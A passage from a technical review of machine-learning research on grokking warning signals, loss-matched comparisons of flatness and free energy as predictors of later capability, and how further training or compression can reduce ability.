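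Xu, who also ran the multi-task compression experiments described earlier, proposes a signal from the loss landscape called the commutator defect. Measuring it involves taking one gradient step on batch A and then one on batch B, then returning to the same starting weights and taking the steps in the opposite order. The defect is the distance between the two endpoints, divided by the product of the lengths of the two single-batch steps from the starting point. It is zero when the order doesn't matter, and it grows when a step on one batch changes the gradient on the other. The signal counts as a warning when the median of five measurements exceeds both 20 and ten times its early value.

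The experiments used two tasks: SCAN, which translates commands such as "jump twice" into actions, and the parentheses task. On SCAN, 12 of 13 runs grokked, and the alarm came before grokking in 11 of those, by 800 to 112,000 steps. On the parentheses task, 15 runs grokked, and the alarm came before grokking in at least 14 of them, by 200 to 65,000 steps.

Xu reports that on SCAN the lead grows as the grokking time to the power 1.18 (R² = 0.99). This close fit doesn't mean that the alarm predicts when grokking will happen. The SCAN alarms all came between steps 700 and 3,000, while grokking came between steps 1,700 and 115,000. If the alarm always went off at step 1,000, a network that groks at step 2,000 would have a lead of 1,000, and one that groks at step 100,000 would have a lead of 99,000. The exponent between those two points is 1.17, even though the alarm came at the same step for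 both networks and so couldn't help predict which would grok first.

At a fixed learning rate, the alarm can even point the wrong way. These are the three parentheses runs with a learning rate of 0.0001:

| Seed | Alarm | Grokking |
|---|---|---|
| 137 | 1,000 | 44,000 |
| 2024 | 9,000 | 32,000 |
| 42 | 13,500 | 29,000 |

Networks with earlier alarms grokked later. The rule may also give false alarms. Xu notes that the defect grew 30- to 50-fold in modular arithmetic networks that didn't grok, which is enough to pass the tenfold part of the rule. A more specific sign is that, just before grokking, the defect lines up two to three times as strongly with the directions the weights are using as with random ones. This alignment didn't appear in controls without weight decay, but a better control would keep the weight decay and prevent generalization in another way.

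Xu also tried to change the defect directly. On the parentheses task, one push that increased it moved grokking from about step 2,900 to 1,500. On SCAN, a similar push stopped the network from grokking, while repeatedly adding a little noise helped slightly. On modular arithmetic, increasing the defect had no effect. Suppressing it delayed or prevented grokking on all three tasks. But Xu suppressed it by removing or penalizing the part of the gradient outside the directions already in use, which could slow the learning of anything new, so this result is weak evidence that the defect itself matters.

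A signal that requires labeled held-out examples is useful only if it changes before test loss and test accuracy, which can be computed from the same examples. Truong describes one such signal by Golwala (2026), the ratio of the distance between classes to the spread within them. Truong also summarizes work by Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), who tested a different signal on runs that grok and runs that don't, and reported how its false alarms and lead time change with the threshold. The same test would show whether the class-distance ratio and the commutator defect can distinguish the two kinds of run.

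## Predicting later capability from models with the same loss

Early-warning signals concern a network's accuracy on the task it is already learning. People who train language models more often want to know how a model will perform later, for example after fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task) or compression. Loss predicts later performance fairly well, so a complexity measure is useful here only if it improves on predictions made from loss alone.

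The right test compares models at matched loss, meaning that their losses differ by no more than a stated tolerance:

1. Collect several models of the same architecture and size, trained on the same amount of data, whose held-out losses agree within the tolerance.
2. Compute the complexity measure for each model before looking at its later performance.
3. Give each model the same later training or compression, and measure the result.
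4. Check whether the measure ranks the results, and whether it does so better than the small remaining differences in loss.

The tolerance for treating two losses as the same should depend on how much capability changes with loss. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Nexus*, trained 3-billion-parameter language models with several optimizers. Compared with AdamW, Muon lowered the pretraining loss by 0.029 and raised average accuracy on eight benchmarks by 2.3 percentage points. If the lower loss caused the whole gain, a loss difference of 0.004 would correspond to about 0.3 points.

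The paper's own method, Nexus, ended with a loss of 1.602 against AdamW's 1.606, but its average accuracy was 3.2 points higher. Accuracy rose from 44% to 59% on grade-school math problems, though it fell from 32.8% to 29.6% on one set of hard science questions. A loss gap of 0.004 can't plausibly explain an average gain of that size, so models with nearly the same loss can differ in ways that affect their later capability.

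### How size and training length create false correlations

Suppose that six models have the same loss but come in three sizes:

| Size | Hessian trace | Later accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 10 | 42% |
| Small | 9 | 40% |
| Medium | 6 | 52% |
| Medium | 5 | 50% |
| Large | 2 | 62% |
| Large | 1 | 60% |

At every size, the flatter of the two models, which has the lower trace, is less accurate. Trace and accuracy still have a correlation of −0.96 across sizes, but only because larger models are both flatter and more accurate.

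Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest* (2021) describes one that appears when researchers compare complexity measures across groups of models. *Evaluating natural language processing models with generalization metrics* (2022) reports signs of another among translation models, some of which were trained with unusually high learning rates. The learning rate can mislead in a similar way. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023), sharpness tracked the learning rate even where the learning rate didn't help predict generalization.

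In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) of the AI company Baseten tested nine base models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on four business tasks. They measured flatness with the Fisher trace, the average squared gradient of the log probability of a token sampled from the model, which equals the Hessian trace for a well-fitted model. The Fisher trace had a rank correlation of −0.90 with quality, compared with −0.35 for loss. But its correlation with model size was −0.95, and controlling for size reduced its correlation with quality to about −0.15.

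The usual formula for partial correlation shows how this can happen. Applied to these figures, it gives a correlation of about 0.93 between size and quality. Since the correlation between trace and size is −0.95, size alone would produce a correlation of −0.95 × 0.93, or −0.88, between trace and quality. Part of the link between trace and size may arise because the measure divides the trace by the number of weights, which would give larger models lower values even if every model had the same total trace.

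Training length causes the same problem when the models are checkpoints from a single run, as in the earlier correlations between RankMe and accuracy in Pythia.

### Three ways to reach the same pretraining loss

In 2022, Liu and colleagues generated their own training text so that they could calculate the lowest achievable loss and compare models with the same loss. They produced the text from three sources: a random grammar, a hidden Markov model, in which a chain of unseen states produces the words, and OPT, an existing language model, limited to 2,000 common tokens. They trained models to fill in hidden words. Any model whose predictions match the true probabilities has the minimum loss, which was 3.196 for the grammar text.

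The later tasks included recovering the grammar's hidden categories or the unseen states. Most comparisons used a linear probe, which trains a new output layer while the rest of the model stays fixed. Liu and colleagues found three ways to change later accuracy at almost the same pretraining loss:

- **Train longer.** After the loss had converged, further training raised accuracy by 1.6% on the grammar text and 4.0% on the hidden Markov text.
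- **Use a larger model.** This raised accuracy by 6.9% on the grammar text, 4.5% on the hidden Markov text and 2.0% on the OPT text.
- **Change the training algorithm.** An adversarial version added an objective that deliberately damaged later performance while preserving the pretraining loss.

The grammar results for the third method include a hypothetical model that simply looks up the true probabilities and uses them as its representation:

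| Model | Pretraining loss | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Adversarial training | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The lookup table has the best possible loss but the worst accuracy, so good predictions don't guarantee representations that are useful for other tasks.

In each comparison, models with a lower Hessian trace had higher accuracy. On a third grammar task, the ordinary model had a trace of 8.0 and an accuracy of 55.7%, while the adversarial one had a trace of 19.3 and an accuracy of 50.2%. Among models of different sizes, the trace fell from 19.8 to 12.6 as accuracy rose from 40.4% to 50.5%.

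To compare traces across model sizes, Liu and colleagues treated each small model as a large one with duplicated parts. In the earlier two-weight network, replacing the unit with two copies, each with weights a/√2 and b/√2, changes neither the output nor the trace, which stays at a² + b². This puts the models on a common scale, but it doesn't remove other effects of size.

They also proved a link between flatness and transfer for a toy language of matched brackets. A network can fill in a hidden bracket by counting left and right brackets with two neurons, only one of which is active for any input. It can also combine many random features whose contributions partly cancel. Both solutions predict perfectly, but the cancellation raises the trace, so the counting solution is the flattest. With that solution, n labelled examples are enough to learn the imbalance in any string with probability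 at least 1 − 2^(−n).

The experiments show clearly that pretraining loss doesn't determine later performance, but they are weaker evidence that flatness does. Two of the comparisons also varied training length or model size. The adversarial comparison held the architecture fixed, but its extra objective could have hurt transfer and increased sharpness without one causing the other. Liu and colleagues also note that reaching the minimum loss on real text currently takes too much computation.

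### Free energy for choosing checkpoints

Munn and Wei (2025), in *A Bayesian Model Selection Criterion for Selecting Pretraining Checkpoints*, choose which checkpoint to adapt to a new task using the free energy introduced earlier, which is roughly nL + λ log n for n examples. A checkpoint should adapt well if many nearby weight settings already do well on the new task. Data for that task often aren't available during pretraining, so Munn and Wei compute the free energy on the pretraining data instead.

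The pretraining loss and LLC provably bound the leading terms of the free energy on the new task. The bound depends on M, the largest ratio of an example's probability in the new task to its probability in pretraining. If the new task contains examples that never occur in pretraining, M is infinite and the bound is useless. The proof also assumes that the LLC is no higher on the new task than on the pretraining data.

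Among checkpoints with equal loss, the rule picks the one with the lowest LLC. It can also pick a simpler checkpoint with a higher loss if the new task has few enough examples. If the simpler checkpoint's LLC is lower by Δλ and its loss is higher by ΔL, the rule picks it when m/log m is less than Δλ/(M × ΔL), where m is the number of examples in the new task. With Δλ = 50 and ΔL = 0.1, the rule picks the simpler checkpoint up to about 1,900 examples if M = 2, but only up to about 280 if M = 10.

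To estimate the free energy, Munn and Wei sample weights near the checkpoint using SGLD, with an inverse temperature of 1/log n, and multiply the samples' average loss by n, the number of examples. They vary only the layers below the output layer. Unlike the LLC estimate, this one doesn't subtract the checkpoint's own loss, so with 40,000 examples, a difference of only 0.01 in loss changes the estimate by 400, as much as a difference of about 38 in the LLC.

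They trained ResNet-18 on images from 64 classes, varying the learning rate, batch size and momentum. They then fine-tuned it on 20 new classes, using either most of the images or only five images from each of five classes. These are the correlations between each pretraining measure and later accuracy:

| Measure | Most images | Five per class |
|---|---|---|
| Free energy | −0.82 | −0.89 |
| Geometric complexity | −0.77 | −0.44 |
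| Neural collapse | −0.63 | −0.19 |

Geometric complexity measures how strongly a network's features respond to changes in its input. Free energy predicted later capability best, especially with few images. Experiments with another architecture and dataset gave similar results. Training loss often ended at a similar value across settings, so it helped little in choosing between them.

However, the learning rate, batch size and momentum could affect free energy and later accuracy separately. The table doesn't show whether free energy predicts accuracy when these settings are held fixed. The method is also hard to apply to models with tens of billions of weights. Munn and Wei's theoretical link between free energy and test error covers only Bayesian fine-tuning.

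### Flatness after fine-tuning

O'Neill and colleagues held model size fixed in their main experiment. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the four business tasks, in 224 configurations with different learning rates and batch sizes. Some runs updated all the weights, while others used LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the model. Within each recipe (a given model, task and fine-tuning method), they compared how well loss and the Fisher trace ranked the fine-tuned models by answer quality.

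Lower loss correlated with higher quality for both models and both methods, with rank correlations from −0.38 to −0.88. The trace correlated more weakly with quality in every case, and for Llama with all weights updated, sharper models did slightly better. O'Neill and colleagues had decided that the flatness hypothesis would fail if the trace did not add ranking information at matched loss, and they concluded that it did not reliably do so.

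They then compared only pairs whose losses were within 0.01 of each other. The flatter model did better in 57–77% of these pairs, so flatness may have a small effect that the broader comparison missed. The strongest result was for Qwen with all weights updated, where the flatter model did better in 17 of 22 pairs (p ≈ 0.008). That p-value is too low, because the 22 pairs came from only 32 configurations, so some configurations must appear in more than one pair.

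The trace was more informative about general ability, as measured by IFEval, a test of following varied instructions. The comparison used the lowest-loss checkpoint from AdamW and from Muon on each of four tasks. Across these eight checkpoints, the rank correlation with IFEval score was −0.71 for the trace and −0.36 for loss. On every task, the Muon checkpoint was flatter and scored higher on IFEval. But with only eight checkpoints, −0.71 narrowly misses the usual 5% significance threshold, and Muon could preserve general ability for reasons other than flatness.

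The two experiments tested different claims, so these findings don't simply refute the 2022 results. Liu and colleagues compared pretrained models with the same pretraining loss and measured their transfer to other tasks. O'Neill and colleagues varied the fine-tuning settings for a fixed base model and mainly measured quality on the task they had trained it on. For the LoRA runs, they computed the trace over only the added matrices.

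A third experiment varied the number of passes through the data. Among models with the same loss, sharper ones had slightly lower general ability (−0.19) but higher quality on the new task (+0.34). Flatness may therefore help a model keep its existing abilities without making it better at the new task.

### Making models flatter on purpose

Changing flatness directly tests its effects better than looking for correlations. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) changed it with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*. For each batch, SAM moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. This favors weights where nearby settings also have low loss, but it roughly doubles the computation per step.

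Models with 60 million parameters were pretrained with SAM or AdamW and then fine-tuned on computer code. At the same fine-tuning loss, the loss on pretraining data rose by about 0.1 for the SAM model and 0.5 for the AdamW model. SAM models also forgot less when their pretraining loss matched that of the AdamW models, so slower learning doesn't explain the difference.

Their explanation is that the rise in loss is roughly ½d²κ, where d is the distance the weights move during fine-tuning and κ is the curvature in that direction. If d is 0.1 and κ is 100, the loss rises by 0.5, and cutting κ to 20 reduces the rise to 0.1. SAM lowered the measured curvature in the fine-tuning direction. The formula usually overestimated the forgetting, especially when fine-tuning moved the weights further.

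The benefit also appeared in OLMo-2-1B, a model already trained on 4 trillion tokens. Watts and colleagues trained it on another 50 billion tokens with either SAM or its normal recipe. The average benchmark scores were 42.9 with SAM and 43.2 without. After fine-tuning on three datasets, the SAM version had forgotten 22–35% less, but SAM did not reduce forgetting after fine-tuning on a fourth dataset, about music. When they stored the weights in 4 bits each, the SAM version lost 40% less performance. These experiments support flatness as a predictor of how well a model tolerates later changes, though they don't completely isolate its effect because SAM changes the whole course of training.

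Two models with the same loss and the same flatness can still perform differently on new tasks. Chen and colleagues attribute the gains from Nexus to closeness, meaning how near the model's weights are to the best weights for each source of training data. In a simplified case where all losses have the same curvature a, the expected loss on a new task exceeds the pretraining loss by aσ²/K, where K is the number of data sources and σ² is the spread of their best weights.

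### When further training or compression costs ability

A simpler model can also lose abilities. The regression transformer became less accurate on unusually large inputs as it simplified, and reinforcement learning lowered a language model's RankMe while making its solutions less varied.

Even ordinary test accuracy can fall long after grokking. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) trained a three-layer network on 1,000 handwritten digits for 10 million steps without weight decay. Test accuracy peaked at about 1 million steps and then fell to about 50%, while training accuracy stayed perfect. With a small amount of weight decay, test accuracy fell only slightly. Test accuracy also collapsed in a transformer trained on modular addition.

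*Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (2025), an earlier paper on the effect, found that the weight norm kept rising, which doesn't fit an explanation of this collapse as simplification. But activation sparsity, the share of inactive units, generally kept rising too, and that would normally count as simplification. A measure of circuit complexity stayed nearly flat. Neither sparsity nor circuit complexity was a clear warning sign that the network was losing its ability to generalize.

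Prakash and Martin's best signal came from shuffling the entries of each weight matrix and looking for eigenvalues far larger than a random matrix should have. Shuffling removes the arrangement of the weights, so these outliers come from an unusual distribution of values. The digit network had none before the collapse, but its first layer had an average of 7.5 by the end. However, outliers also appeared with weight decay, when accuracy barely fell, so their presence alone isn't enough to tell how much ability the network has lost.

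AdamW may be part of the cause. With a learning rate of 0.0005 and ε of 10⁻⁸, its effective learning rate can reach 50,000 once gradients become tiny, as in Mehendale and Chopra's network. Repeating the run with a larger ε would test this.

In language models, further pretraining can improve the base model but make it worse after fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B to follow instructions. The checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens scored lower than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, by up to 3% on an instruction-following test and about 2% on science questions. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo model showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens.

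The OLMo-1B checkpoints also differed in learning rate. To remove that difference, Springer and colleagues trained small models for different lengths of time and lowered the learning rate to zero in each run. The longer a model had trained, the more its loss rose when they added a fixed amount of noise to its weights.

They explain this with a linear network that learns one direction at a time, strongest first. Learning a direction of strength s lowers the loss by s². But if each weight in the two d × d matrices then receives noise of standard deviation γ, the new direction adds at least 2dγ²s to the loss. Learning a direction weaker than 2dγ² therefore increases the noisy network's loss. With d = 50 and γ = 0.1, that threshold is 1. In this model, the harm comes from the network growing more complex as it uses more directions, rather than from simplification.

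In *Compression Through Time*, Kopp, Pernkopf and Geiger (2026) describe a case where compression itself may do harm. They studied LSTMs, networks that read a sequence one step at a time and carry information forward. Each layer had ten units that output only −1 or 1, so its output could take at most 1,024 patterns. The entropy of these patterns often fell toward the end of a sequence, so the compression occurred over the steps of the input rather than over training.

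Higher average entropy correlated with better test accuracy in five of eight comparisons across four datasets and two network depths, with correlations from 0.31 to 0.45. The other three correlations were not statistically significant. A network with little memory may need every pattern for later steps, so compressing too early can discard information it still needs. Kopp and colleagues suggest that compression could still help networks with spare capacity. Their comparison didn't match the networks on loss, so it supports this explanation only indirectly.

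### What a measured simplification lets you predict

As a practical rule, a fall in a complexity measure supports a prediction only about the property it describes, unless a matched-loss test on similar models has linked it to something more:

| What fell at matched loss | Reasonable prediction |
|---|---|
| Damage from weight noise, or curvature in the directions fine-tuning takes | Less forgetting after fine-tuning of similar size, and less damage from storing the weights in fewer bits |
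| Free energy | Better transfer to related tasks, for small image classifiers trained in a similar way |
| Weight norm, effective rank or RankMe | Nothing about later capability without a test on similar models |

Anyone with several comparable models can run that test before relying on a measure. It should include loss as a baseline, keep the training recipe fixed and check the result on new models. Combining two measures may work better than using one. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested sixteen pairs of sharpness and complexity measures and found that well-chosen pairs explained generalization well in a range of settings. The results depended heavily on how far the sharpness measure moved the weights, so the distance should match the later change of interest.

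With only one run, it is better to compare checkpoints from before and after the simplification by putting both through the planned fine-tuning or compression. If the later checkpoint does better at nearly the same loss, that is direct evidence that the extra training helped, though not that simplification was the cause. This comparison can also take less computation than estimating the LLC.
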